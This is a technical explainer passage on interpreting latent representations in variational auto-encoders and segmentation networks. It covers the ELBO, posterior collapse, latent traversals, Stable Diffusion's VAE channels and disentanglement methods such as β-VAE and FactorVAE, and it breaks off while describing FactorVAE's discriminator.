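# Interpretable latent representations from variational auto-encoders and image segmentation networks

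## Latent representations, image segmentation and what it means to interpret them

A latent representation is the internal description of an image that a neural network computes on the way to its output, usually a list or a grid of numbers. What each number stands for is determined by training, which adjusts the network on many example images until its output is good enough, rather than by a person choosing it in advance. Interpreting a latent representation means working out what its numbers stand for in terms people already use. For example, one number might follow the size of an object, or a group of numbers might mark out a wheel.

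Variational auto-encoders (VAEs) and image segmentation networks are both suited to interpretation. A VAE compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them, and some of those numbers may vary with properties such as size or tilt. A segmentation network divides an image into regions, which often match objects or their parts.

One reason to examine a network's internal representations is that it can give the right answer for bad reasons. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, describe a network trained to recognise attributes of faces. Its score for "lipstick" hardly changed when experimenters masked the mouth or pasted in a different one, because the network relied on other features that often appeared with lipstick in the training photographs. Its accuracy on ordinary test images did not reveal this.

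### Encoders, decoders and generative factors

A computer stores a 64 × 64 black image with a white heart on it as 4,096 numbers, one for each pixel, but a person could describe it with five: shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is a dataset of such images. It contains one noise-free image for every combination of three shapes (square, ellipse and heart), six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, for a total of 737,280 images.

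These five properties are the generative factors of dSprites, meaning the properties that varied when the program made the images. *Gated Variational AutoEncoders* (2019) uses that term. The dataset's documentation calls them "latent factors", which can be confusing because they are stored in a file alongside the images and no network has computed them. It is more useful to reserve "latent factor" for a number, or group of numbers, that a network computes and that tracks one property or one part of the image.

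An encoder is the network that turns an image into a latent representation, and a decoder is the network that turns the representation back into an image. Shi (2026), in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, trained such a pair on dSprites with ten latent dimensions, a latent dimension being one number in the representation. The encoder takes in 4,096 pixel values and puts out ten numbers, and the decoder has only those ten from which to redraw the picture. Training compares the redrawn picture with the original and adjusts both networks to shrink the difference. (A VAE adds a further demand: the encoder outputs a probability distribution, which training keeps close to a fixed prior.)

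None of this uses the recorded factor values. Ten numbers are more than enough to encode five factors, but no single number has to represent the heart's size for the decoder to redraw it. In principle, the decoder could work equally well from a code in which every number mixes size with position. Researchers call a representation disentangled when each latent dimension varies with one generative factor and does not vary with the others.

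The dSprites dataset includes the true values of the factors that generated each image, so anyone can check whether a latent dimension matches one of them. MNIST, the other small dataset common in this field, consists of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. Its labels give the digit but not the slant or thickness of the stroke, so a claim that a latent dimension follows slant relies on visual inspection.

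Even in dSprites, the image does not always determine the recorded rotation. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, while a heart looks the same only after a full turn. Shi points out that this symmetry makes many of the 40 recorded angles indistinguishable in the image. The experiments in *DSReg* (2026) therefore restrict rotation to a quarter turn. Generative factors describe how an image was made, and no encoder, however well trained, can recover more about them than the pixels show.

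### Segmentation, masks and the U-Net

Segmentation assigns every pixel to a class, an object or a part. A mask is the set of pixels that make up one region. Some masks give each pixel a weight between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. A single mask is enough for the white heart.

A photograph can be segmented correctly in several ways, depending on the purpose. Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018) describe the main ones in *Panoptic Segmentation*. Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a class label, so two cars parked bumper to bumper form one region labelled "car". Instance segmentation gives each countable object its own mask, which separates the cars but leaves out sky and road. Panoptic segmentation, which they propose, gives every pixel both a class and an object number, but ignores the number for uncountable material such as grass. Part segmentation labels the parts of an object, such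 as the wheels of a car or the wings of an aircraft.

In practice, people choose the parts that a segmentation network learns to label. In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 406,364 part masks on 100,000 photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and they first had to decide what the parts of each object were. For a hammer they used Wikidata, a public knowledge base, which lists a handle, striker and hammerhead. Where Wikidata had no clear list they asked volunteers, who thought head, body, foot and tail were enough for most four-legged animals but wanted to add horns for a ram. Nobody could settle on parts for the flatworm, so the team counted the whole animal as one part. A network trained on such masks reproduces these choices along with whatever it learns about the objects themselves.

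The boundary of a region can be as ambiguous as its label. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) built a network that takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returns a mask for every matching object. They collected test annotations from three experts and adapted their scoring to accept several valid interpretations, because a phrase like "mirror" does not specify whether to include the frame.

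The U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed for microscope images, is the easiest network to follow from image to mask. It has two halves.

- The downsampling path applies two convolutions, each of which computes new values as weighted sums over 3 × 3 patches, and sets negative results to zero. It then keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the height and width of the grid, while the number of values held at each position doubles. After several rounds each position draws on a wide area of the image, at the price of exact location.
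- The upsampling path enlarges the grid again step by step. At each step a skip connection supplies a copy of the grid that the downsampling path had computed at the matching resolution, and further convolutions merge the fine detail in that copy with the wider context coming up from below. The last layer turns the 64 values at each pixel into one score per class, and a final formula converts the scores into probabilities.

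*U-Net and its variants for Medical Image Segmentation* (2022) describes the U-Net as an encoder and a decoder with a lower-dimensional latent representation between them. This resembles an auto-encoder, but a U-Net is trained to match a map that people have annotated rather than to reproduce the input image. The skip connections are a more important difference for interpretation. Shi's decoder receives only ten numbers, so those numbers contain everything about the input that can reach the redrawn picture. In a U-Net, the skip connections carry considerable detail around the coarsest grid, so a person who interprets only that grid misses part of what the output depends on.

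The usual score for a mask is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true mask divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose the true region is a square of 10 × 10 pixels, and the predicted mask has the right size and shape but is two pixels too far to the right. The two masks share 8 × 10 = 80 pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the IoU is 80/120, or about 0.67. If the image is 64 × 64, only 40 of its 4,096 pixels are labelled wrongly, so 99% are correct. A network that found nothing would still label nearly 98% of the pixels correctly, but its IoU would be zero.

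If the mask moves two pixels further, the IoU drops to 60/140, or 0.43. Kirillov and colleagues would then count the square as missed, because they match a predicted region to a true one only when the IoU exceeds 0.5. Panoptic masks cannot overlap, so at most one prediction can pass that threshold for a given object. Ronneberger and colleagues reached an average IoU of 92% on a set of cell images with 35 partly annotated training pictures, compared with 83% for the next best method. On a harder set with 20 training pictures, they reached 77.5%, compared with 46% for the next best method.

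### Properties and parts

A part is a region of the picture that someone can outline. Tilt, size and hue are properties that vary by degree, and tilt has no particular location in the picture.

Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, compare how hue and size affect the pixels in images of one coloured object on a black background. A change of hue alters every pixel the object covers, while a change of size alters only a thin band along its edge. If change is measured as the straight-line distance between the old and new lists of pixel values, the effect of a small step in hue grows in proportion to the object's size, *s*, and the effect of a small step in size grows roughly in proportion to √*s*. The ratio of the hue effect to the size effect therefore grows as √*s*. It rises by a factor of about 1.4 over their images, in which the largest object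 is twice the size of the smallest. Hue and size vary independently in this dataset, but they act on overlapping pixels and at rates that depend on each other, so no division of the image into regions could separate them.

Datasets that include both parts and attributes record them differently. In *PACO* (Ramanathan, Kalia and colleagues, 2023), annotators drew masks for parts and assigned labels for attributes, using a vocabulary of 29 colours, 10 patterns and markings, 13 materials and 3 levels of reflectance. For example, an annotator would outline the handle of a cup and label that outline "red".

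VAE dimensions usually represent properties, since each one is a number that can vary continuously, and masks usually represent parts. This division has exceptions. Shape in dSprites is a property, but it has only three discrete values, with nothing between a square and a heart. Some properties can also be computed directly from a mask, since its pixel count gives size and the average of its pixel coordinates gives position.

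A segmentation model offers a representation to interpret in three places:

- **The output map.** People chose its classes, so each region arrives with a name, or at least with an outline that a person can compare with the photograph.
- **The hidden activations**, which are the values the layers compute in between. These come without names. Zhang and Zhu report that a single filter, one of the pattern detectors in a convolutional layer, may respond both to the head of an object and to its tail, so that no everyday word fits it.
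- **The regions it supplies to another encoder.** Li and colleagues describe earlier two-stage models that first segment an object into parts and then classify it from the predicted parts. A second encoder can likewise compute a latent vector from each region. A person who can read the mask may still be unable to read the numbers computed from it.

### Naming, predicting and relying

"Interpretable" can mean several things that do not come as a package.

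Naming is the weakest form of interpretation. A person looks at what a latent factor does and names it, typically from a latent traversal, which is a row of images made by changing one latent dimension step by step while holding the others fixed. Prediction is more demanding because the person must be able to say what a given change will do before seeing the result. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) turns this into a task in which people adjust a model's latent dimensions until its output matches a target image. Reliance is the most demanding because the name has to hold for images the person has not examined and for a retrained model.

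The same scheme applies to masks, except that prediction makes sense only where something downstream uses the mask, because a segmentation network's output map has no decoder after it. With a two-stage classifier, for instance, a person could erase the wheels from the part map and predict whether the output will still be "car".

Gupta and colleagues found a factor that passes one test and fails another. They trained a β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable weight on staying close to the prior, on 100,000 images in which only hue and size varied. They then took six images with objects of equal size but different hues, and swept the latent dimension most closely associated with hue. In each sweep, the object passed through a series of colours. Anyone shown one sweep would call the dimension "hue", and with a little practice could predict the next colour for that image. But each sweep stayed within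 one of two separate arcs of the colour circle, depending on the starting image. Someone who had learned the dimension from an image on one arc would predict the wrong colours for an image on the other.

Part of the trouble is that hues form a circle, while a single latent dimension is a line with two ends, so the circle has to be cut somewhere to fit on it. Gupta and colleagues also measured how fully the best single dimension determines the hue, on a scale where 1 means completely. The β-VAE scored 0.67 and their own method 0.89, though they had given theirs the circular layout in advance.

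Retraining can also make a dimension's label wrong. In one of Shi's models, vertical position corresponds to latent dimension 6, and in another to dimension 8. A label such as "dimension 6 is height" therefore applies only to one trained model. The two models had somewhat different training objectives and Shi used only one random seed, so the comparison doesn't measure how much repeated runs of the same setup would differ. Renumbering is easy to fix, since a new traversal will show which dimension now corresponds to height. The problem with the β-VAE's hue dimension is harder to fix because it occurs within a single trained model and isn't visible in one row of images.

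## How a variational auto-encoder encodes an image

The decoder in an ordinary auto-encoder receives the exact numbers that the encoder computed, while the decoder in a VAE has to reconstruct the image from values sampled at random from the encoder's probability distributions. Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the method and its name in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014) independently arrived at the same training objective in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*.

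### One training step

Suppose the image is the white heart from dSprites and the VAE has ten latent dimensions. A training step then runs as follows.

1. The encoder takes in the pixels and outputs twenty numbers: a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent dimension. These define ten normal distributions.
2. For each dimension, the program draws a random number ε from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and computes z = μ + σε. With μ = 2, σ = 0.1 and ε = −0.5, the sampled value is 1.95.
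3. The decoder turns the ten sampled values into an image.
4. The program computes the loss. One part is the reconstruction error, which grows with the difference between the new image and the original. The other is a KL divergence for each dimension, which grows as that dimension's distribution moves away from the prior, here the standard normal distribution.
5. The program works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight of the two networks, and shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers it.

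Kingma and Welling processed 100 images at a time and found that one random draw per image was enough at that batch size.

Step 5 depends on the formula in step 2, which is called the reparameterization trick. If the program drew z directly from a distribution, no formula would link that draw to the encoder's weights. Writing z as μ + σε confines the randomness to ε, which doesn't depend on the weights. Raising μ by 0.01 then raises z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 changes z by 0.01ε, so the program can trace the loss back through the decoder and the sampled value to the encoder. Another method could estimate the same slopes, but Kingma and Welling considered it too noisy to be practical.

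During training, the decoder receives values sampled around μ and has to produce the same heart from all of them. It therefore learns to filter out small variations in the code, as Leeb, Bauer and colleagues point out in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*.

### The evidence lower bound

Both parts of the loss come from the same aim, which is to find weights that give the training images a high probability p(x). To generate an image, a VAE draws z from the prior p(z), and the decoder converts z into a distribution over images, p(x|z). Computing p(x) directly would mean adding up the contributions of every possible z, which is infeasible when the decoder is a neural network. Training therefore maximises a quantity that can never exceed ln p(x).

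The derivation starts from the definition of conditional probability, p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z|x), which holds for any z. Let q(z|x) be the distribution that the encoder outputs. Taking logarithms, then adding and subtracting ln q(z|x), gives

ln p(x) = [ln p(x, z) − ln q(z|x)] + [ln q(z|x) − ln p(z|x)]

Now average both sides over values of z drawn from q(z|x), writing E for that average. The left side does not contain z, so it stays the same. The average of the second bracket is the KL divergence of q(z|x) from p(z|x), and a KL divergence is never negative. Dropping it leaves a lower bound:

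ln p(x) ≥ E[ln p(x, z) − ln q(z|x)]

Since p(x, z) = p(x|z) p(z), the right side splits into two terms:

E[ln p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

This is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), where "evidence" means p(x). The loss in step 4 is the negative ELBO.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. If the model assumes that each pixel carries normally distributed noise with variance v, the term equals the squared error between the image and its reconstruction divided by −2v, plus a constant. The value of v thus sets the relative weight of the two terms, since lowering the squared error by 2v raises the first term by one nat, the unit of information based on natural logarithms (about 1.44 bits). The second term penalizes moving the encoder's distributions away from the prior.

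### What a latent dimension costs

The program can compute the second term exactly, since both distributions are normal. Kingma and Welling give the formula. For one dimension it is

KL = 0.5(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

and the costs of the separate dimensions add up. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, this is 0.5(4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.605), or about 3.81 nats. Exactly 2 of those nats come from the distance of the mean from zero, and the other 1.81 come from the narrowness of the distribution. Halving a small σ adds about 0.69 nats.

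The KL penalty for a latent dimension is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. If the encoder outputs those values for every image, the decoder receives noise with the same distribution in that dimension whether the image shows a heart or a square, so the dimension carries no information about the image.

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each latent dimension as a noisy communication channel. The KL divergence, averaged over the dataset, is an upper limit on how much information about the image the channel transmits. To send more, the encoder has to spread the means further apart or narrow the distributions, and both increase the KL divergence. Suppose σ is 0.1 for every image and the means are spread around zero with an average μ² of 0.99. The average KL divergence is then 2.30 nats, which is ln 10, the information needed to pick one of ten equally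 likely options.

### Why some dimensions go silent

Using a dimension lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction term by more than it increases the KL term. By the conversion above, a dimension that adds 2.30 nats to the KL term has to reduce the squared error by more than 4.6v on average. If no remaining information about the images would reduce the error that much, the loss is lowest when μ is near 0 and σ is near 1 for every image, and the decoder ignores the dimension. This is called posterior collapse because the approximate posterior, q(z|x), nearly matches the prior in that dimension.

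The trade-off is easiest to follow in a VAE whose encoder and decoder are both linear. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues proved that the optimal model of this kind finds the principal components of the data, the directions in which the images vary most (*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, 2019). Their formulas imply that a component along which the images have variance λ gets σ = √(v/λ) and an average KL divergence of 0.5 ln(λ/v). If λ is 100 times v, σ is 0.1 and the divergence is 2.30 nats, as in the example above. As λ falls towards v, σ rises to 1 and the divergence falls to zero. If λ is below v, the model leaves the component out and treats that variation as pixel noise.

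Lucas and colleagues then trained non-linear VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on MNIST, after transforming the pixel values. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL divergence was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images. With v fixed at 10, about 90% of the dimensions collapsed. The share fell to 27% at v = 1, a common default in public code, to 3% at v = 0.1, and to zero at v = 0.01. The pattern was less regular for photographs of faces, with 2.5% of dimensions collapsed at v = 1 and 33% at v = 0.1.

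In other runs, the MNIST model learned the assumed noise, v, along with its weights. Runs that started at v = 10 ended near 1.3 with 74% of dimensions collapsed, while runs that started at 0.001 ended near 1.2 with 27% collapsed. The number of active dimensions is therefore a poor guide to how many properties vary in a dataset, because it also depends on the assumed noise and its value at the start of training.

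Researchers disagree about what causes posterior collapse. Most earlier work attributed it to the KL term. Lucas and colleagues showed that in the linear case ln p(x) itself has collapsed solutions where training can get stuck, and that the ELBO adds no new ones. In *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, Wang and Ziyin (2022) attribute collapse in a broader class of linear models to the prior pulling too strongly on the means relative to the likelihood. These explanations differ less than they seem to, since ln p(x) already includes the prior.

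A flexible decoder can also cause posterior collapse. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes the problem in text models, whose decoders can often ignore the latent dimensions. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) uses Bayes' rule to prove that, whatever the cause, the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the image is equally probable under every value of the latent variable. The image then gives no way to infer that value.

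A silent, or passive, dimension can still carry some information. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) divides dimensions into active ones, with small σ, and passive ones, with μ near 0 and σ near 1. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, also discuss mixed dimensions, which are active for some images and passive for others, as can happen when a feature appears in only part of the dataset. They found that the means of passive dimensions still vary slightly with the image, and that including them gave classifiers a small but consistent improvement once the values had been rescaled. Deleting the passive dimensions therefore loses a little information, even though the decoder did not use it.

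### Similar images, nearby codes and blur

The KL cost also affects how close images are to one another in the latent space. It is lower when the distributions are broad and their means are close to zero, so the distributions of different images tend to overlap. If two images have means 0.1 apart in one dimension, with σ = 0.1 for both, many sampled values could have come from either image, but the decoder can give only one output for each value. Burgess and colleagues argue that the resulting error is smallest when the two images look alike, so training places similar images next to each other. Similar images here are those with close pixel values, which need not match a person's sense of similarity.

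One experiment used images of a soft white blob at different positions on a black background. A standard VAE encoded the blob's two coordinates in four latent dimensions. Small changes to the code usually moved the blob a little, but at some points the blob jumped, and near those points the decoder sometimes drew two blobs. A VAE with a much heavier weight on the KL term used two dimensions and had no such jumps.

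Overlap is also one reason why reconstructions blur. Suppose a sampled value fits two training images equally well, and they differ in one pixel, which is black (0) in one and white (1) in the other. If the decoder outputs 0 or 1, the squared error is 0 for one image and 1 for the other, an average of 0.5. If it outputs 0.5, the error is 0.25 for both. Mid-grey therefore minimises the loss, even though neither image has it at that pixel. When the code leaves the exact position of an edge uncertain, the same averaging turns the edge into a gradual fade.

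Burgess and colleagues measured how this uncertainty shrinks as more information gets through. They trained a simplified model that took the true dSprites factors as input and added noise to them, and raised the permitted KL divergence during training. At 3.1 nats, the reconstructions were blurry and showed only the shape's position. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8, at which point the reconstructions were close to the originals.

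The blur is consistent with a capacity of 3.1 nats, which the model split equally between horizontal and vertical position. Each got 1.55 nats, enough to distinguish at most about five positions (e^1.55 ≈ 4.7), while dSprites has 32 in each direction. The model encoded position first because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place adds more pixel error than getting its other properties wrong. A tightly limited code may therefore omit a property that changes few pixels, even if it matters a lot to people.

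### Making and reading a latent traversal

To make a latent traversal, a person encodes a starting image, keeps the ten means, then replaces one mean with a series of values and decodes each version. The values commonly run from −3 to 3, a range that contains 99.7% of values under the prior. Burgess and colleagues sort the rows, one per latent dimension, by average KL divergence, which puts the most informative dimensions at the top and those that carry almost no information at the bottom.

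A row in which nothing changes suggests a silent dimension. If only the heart's height changes, the dimension may encode vertical position. If the heart moves and grows at the same time, the dimension seems to mix two properties. A sudden jump suggests that neighbouring codes do not always represent similar images, as with the standard VAE's blobs.

Each row depends on its starting image, as the hue dimension in Gupta and colleagues' β-VAE showed. A mixed dimension can also seem to have no effect on one starting image but a visible effect on another. A published figure with one or two starting images may show the cases that worked best, so rows from randomly selected images are stronger evidence.

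A traversal can also leave the region of latent space that encoded images occupy. Suppose a VAE represents rotation as a point on a circle of radius 1 in two latent dimensions. A traversal that starts at (1, 0) and raises the second value to 2 ends at (1, 2), where there are no encoded images, but the decoder still outputs an image. If the encoder maps that image to the nearest point on the circle, the new code is about (0.45, 0.89). The first value has changed from 1 to about 0.45, although the traversal was supposed to hold it fixed.

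Leeb and colleagues turn this into a measurement. They change dimension *j* at random, decode, encode the result again and record how far each dimension *k* has moved. On their scale, a score of 0 for dimension *j* itself means the encoder detects no change, which is often a sign of collapse, and a score near 1 means it recovers the new value almost completely. Scores between different dimensions show links like the one in the circle, and suggest which dimensions to interpret together. The method needs no labels, but it misses any change the encoder does not detect, and it can give wrong results when decoded pictures are unlike the training images.

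Finally, a traversal varies one dimension at a time. With ten dimensions and seven values for each, a full set of rows contains 70 pictures, but those values have about 282 million possible combinations (7¹⁰). If two properties interact, or one property is spread over several dimensions, the rows may show little evidence of it.

### The grids inside image generators

The main use of VAEs in 2025 and 2026 is to compress images for text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers train a VAE once and then freeze it. In a latent diffusion model, a second network learns to remove noise from the VAE's latent representations. To make a new picture, that network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the text prompt,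 and the VAE's decoder converts the result into pixels. This takes less computation than removing noise from the pixels directly, because the latent representation is smaller.

Developers tune these VAEs for faithful reconstruction. They multiply the KL term by about 0.000001, so the 3.81 nats of the earlier example would add only about 0.000004 to the loss. The term then does very little to broaden the distributions, make them overlap or leave dimensions unused. Training also includes a perceptual loss, which compares the features that another network computes from each image, and an adversarial loss, which penalises reconstructions that a further network can distinguish from real photographs.

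Stable Diffusion's encoder outputs a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position, 16,384 in all. Some newer models have 32 numbers at each position. An object's location is given by where its values lie in the grid, so no single number has to represent it. Because there are far too many numbers to examine one by one, researchers usually study a whole channel, meaning the same entry at every position.

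Colour is fairly easy to find in these grids. In *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025), Arias, Solà and colleagues encoded 300 plain coloured images and averaged each channel over the grid, which left four numbers per image. Three combinations of those numbers accounted for more than 99% of the variation. One followed brightness and depended mainly on channels 1 and 2. The other two, which depended mainly on channels 3 and 4, arranged the hues in a circle.

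Plain images have no shapes, so the same team encoded 80 grey patterns and decoded them with some channels set to zero. They scored structural similarity to the original on a scale where an all-zero code is 0% and the full code is 100%. Channel 1 alone recovered 72% and channel 4 alone 56%, so channel 4 carries shape as well as colour. These percentages warrant some caution because even the full code gave a similarity of only 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. Setting whole channels to zero may also move the code outside the region that real images occupy.

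Santamaria and colleagues used photographs to compare the VAEs of five text-to-image models. To traverse a whole channel, they added the same amount to it at every position and decoded the result. Small additions changed the colour without changing the content, while larger ones also altered edges and textures. Most channels shifted the image towards a mixture of colours, and different channels often had similar effects, so "channel 3 is green" would be a poor label. By combining the responses of all the channels, the researchers could still recover one direction for brightness and two for opponent colours, roughly red against green and blue against yellow.

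The team used these directions to build a tool that corrects an object's colour while the image is still being generated. The tool measures the colour, locates the object with a SAM 3 mask, and moves the latent values inside the mask towards the requested colour. On one set of precisely specified colours, it raised FLUX's accuracy from 6% to 81%, compared with 52% for an earlier method. On a second set, the earlier method was more accurate, with 48% against the tool's 43%. Large corrections sometimes distorted the object, as expected from the traversals.

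The KL term probably contributes little to this readable structure. When the researchers trained small models with three channels, one channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled the opponent colours, both in a VAE and in a plain auto-encoder with no KL term. They attribute the pattern mainly to the statistics of natural photographs, in which brightness and the two opponent-colour axes vary largely independently.

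## Disentanglement as one latent dimension for each property

Santamaria and colleagues had to combine several channels to change brightness alone. An older line of research tries to avoid this step by changing the training objective so that each latent dimension follows one property from the start. Most of its evidence comes from small synthetic images with known generative factors, such as those in dSprites.

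### What the definition requires

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, require a latent dimension that follows one generative factor to be only "relatively invariant" to the others, which makes disentanglement a matter of degree. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, give the ideal case an exact form. Let v₁, …, v_K be the generative factors of an image and z₁, …, z_K its latent values. The representation is fully disentangled if, for every dimension *j*,

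z_j = h_j(v_π(j))

where π matches each dimension to a different factor, and h_j is a smooth function that gives a different output for each value of that factor.

The dimension for size may therefore decrease as size increases, or place small sizes further apart than large ones, and the order of the dimensions doesn't matter. But every heart of a given size must have the same value in that dimension, regardless of its position or orientation. If the encoder has more dimensions than there are factors, the condition applies only to the dimensions that match a factor.

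### Independence, compression and interpretability

Two dimensions are statistically independent if the value of one gives no information about the other. Suppose the horizontal and vertical positions of a shape, *x* and *y*, are independent and follow the same normal distribution. If an encoder outputs (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, these two values are also independent, but moving the shape to the right changes both, so the representation is entangled. Higgins and colleagues make the same point about principal component analysis, whose components don't generally align with the generative factors.

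In a set of real portrait photographs, nearly all the people with moustaches are men. An encoder with one dimension for sex and another for moustaches would meet the definition, but the two dimensions would be correlated because the properties are. A training penalty on dependence between dimensions would therefore penalize a correct encoding. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) assume that the factors vary independently, and acknowledge that this assumption suits synthetic images better than most realistic ones.

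Compression is also distinct from disentanglement. If no latent dimension carries information about the input, the code is as compressed as it can be and its dimensions are independent, but none of them tracks a factor. Conversely, an encoder could record each dSprites factor in its own dimension with far more precision than the decoder needs. That code would be disentangled but less compressed than it could be, since the extra precision increases the KL term.

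A disentangled dimension may also have no name. A program for drawing chairs might have one setting that deepens the seat and splays the legs together. A dimension that follows only this setting satisfies the definition, though no everyday word describes it. Conversely, a dimension that is easy to describe may cover two properties. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a model on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. One of the model's dimensions adds a moustache in one direction and glasses in the other.

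### β-VAE

Higgins and colleagues started from a constrained problem, which was to reconstruct the images as well as possible while keeping the KL divergence below a limit. Rewritten as a single quantity to maximise, this becomes the ELBO with a weight β on its second term:

E[ln p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Setting β = 1 gives an ordinary VAE, while a β-VAE normally uses β > 1. The team expected that limited latent capacity and a prior with independent dimensions would lead the network to the most efficient code, with a separate dimension for each independent factor.

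Raising β worsens reconstruction because of the same trade-off that leaves some dimensions unused in an ordinary VAE. With β = 4, a dimension has to reduce the squared error four times as much to be worth using. Dividing the objective by β shows that it has the same optimum as an ordinary VAE that assumes β times as much noise. Reconstructions become blurrier, and Higgins and colleagues found that some factors disappear from the code, particularly those that change few pixels.

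Raising β too far also harms disentanglement. Once the channel can carry fewer properties than the images contain, the network has to encode several in one dimension. The best value depends on the dataset and the network, and no formula gives it. Higgins and colleagues chose β using a few labelled factors or by inspecting latent traversals, and their values ranged from 4 for dSprites to 250 for CelebA.

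Their first results were visual comparisons of an ordinary VAE with a β-VAE. On images of chairs, the ordinary VAE mixed width with leg style, while the β-VAE gave separate dimensions to width, leg style and viewing angle. The β-VAE could also draw an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination absent from the training images. On CelebA, the ordinary VAE mixed head direction with emotion and gender.

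For a numerical comparison, the team used dSprites and the following test:

1. Choose one factor, such as size, and generate pairs of images that share its value but vary randomly in the other factors.
2. Encode both images of each pair, take the absolute difference in each latent dimension, and average the differences over many pairs.
3. Ask a simple linear classifier to tell from these averages which factor the pairs shared.

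A dimension that follows only size should not differ between images of the same size, so the classifier can easily identify size as the fixed property. Its accuracy was 99.2% with the β-VAE, 61.6% with the ordinary VAE, 84.9% with the first ten principal components and 45.8% with raw pixels. The β-VAE used one dimension each for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and two for rotation, which behaved roughly like the cosine and sine of the angle. In the ordinary VAE, all but one dimension mixed at least two factors.

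The 99.2% score is weaker evidence than it seems. Kim and Mnih showed that a β-VAE could ignore rotation and still score 100%. Three of its dimensions tracked horizontal position, vertical position and size, so when none of them showed a zero difference, the classifier could identify rotation as the shared factor by elimination. Kim and Mnih proposed a stricter test, which holds one factor fixed, finds the latent dimension that varies least, and checks how reliably that dimension identifies the factor. On this test, β-VAEs with β = 4 averaged about 0.73 out of 1 over ten training runs.

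### The three parts of the KL term

Chen and colleagues explained the β-VAE's results by splitting the KL term. Let q(z) be the average of the encoder's distributions over all the training images. To sample from q(z), a program picks a training image at random and draws a code from the encoder's distribution for that image. Let q(z_j) be the distribution of dimension *j* alone in these codes, and let *n* be the index of the training image.

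The KL term is the average of ln q(z|n) − ln p(z). Adding and subtracting ln q(z) and the logarithm of the product ∏q(z_j), and using the fact that the prior treats the dimensions separately, gives

average KL = E[ln(q(z|n) / q(z))] + E[ln(q(z) / ∏q(z_j))] + Σ_j E[ln(q(z_j) / p(z_j))]

- **Information about the individual image** is the first part. It measures how much a code reveals about which training image it came from.
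- **Total correlation** is the second. It measures the dependence among the latent dimensions and is zero only when they are independent. Despite its name, it covers every kind of dependence and not just linear correlation.
- **Distance from the prior** is the last part. It compares the overall distribution of each dimension, across all images, with the standard normal distribution.

If the codes are jointly normal, total correlation has a closed form, which *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives for any number of dimensions. For two dimensions with correlation *r*, it reduces to −0.5 ln(1 − r²).

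Suppose two dimensions with σ = 0.1 each contribute 2.30 nats to the KL term, as in the earlier example, for a total of 4.61. Suppose also that each has a standard normal distribution over the whole dataset, so its distance from the prior is zero. If the two are independent, all 4.61 nats are information about the image. If their correlation is 0.8, the KL total is still 4.61, but 0.51 nats of it is total correlation and only 4.09 is information, because the second dimension partly repeats the first. Under a heavy KL penalty, the network can therefore encode more information for the same KL total by making its dimensions independent.

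Chen and colleagues argue that this pressure on total correlation is why β-VAEs succeed. Their explanation is limited, because replacing the two independent dimensions with the sum and difference from the earlier position example would not change any of the three parts.

### FactorVAE and β-TCVAE

A β-VAE multiplies all three parts of the KL term by β, including the information that the decoder needs. Two methods from 2018 penalise only the total correlation more heavily and leave the rest of the ELBO unchanged. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE subtracts γ times the total correlation from the ELBO. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE multiplies the total correlation inside the KL term by β, which is equivalent to subtracting β − 1 times the total correlation from the ELBO (*A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, 2019). A β-TCVAE with β = 6 therefore has the same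 objective as a FactorVAE with γ = 5.

The methods differ in how they estimate total correlation. Computing it exactly would involve every training image at every step, because q(z) is an average over all of them. FactorVAE uses a second network, called a discriminator:

1. The program encodes a batch of images and draws one code for each.
2. It makes a second set of codes by shuffling the values of each dimension separately across the batch. A shuffled code might combine the size value of one image with the position value of another, so its dimensions are close to independent.
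3. The discriminator learns to estimate the probability *D* that a code is unshuffled.
4. The average of ln(D/(1 − D)) over the unshuffled codes is the estimate of total correlation.

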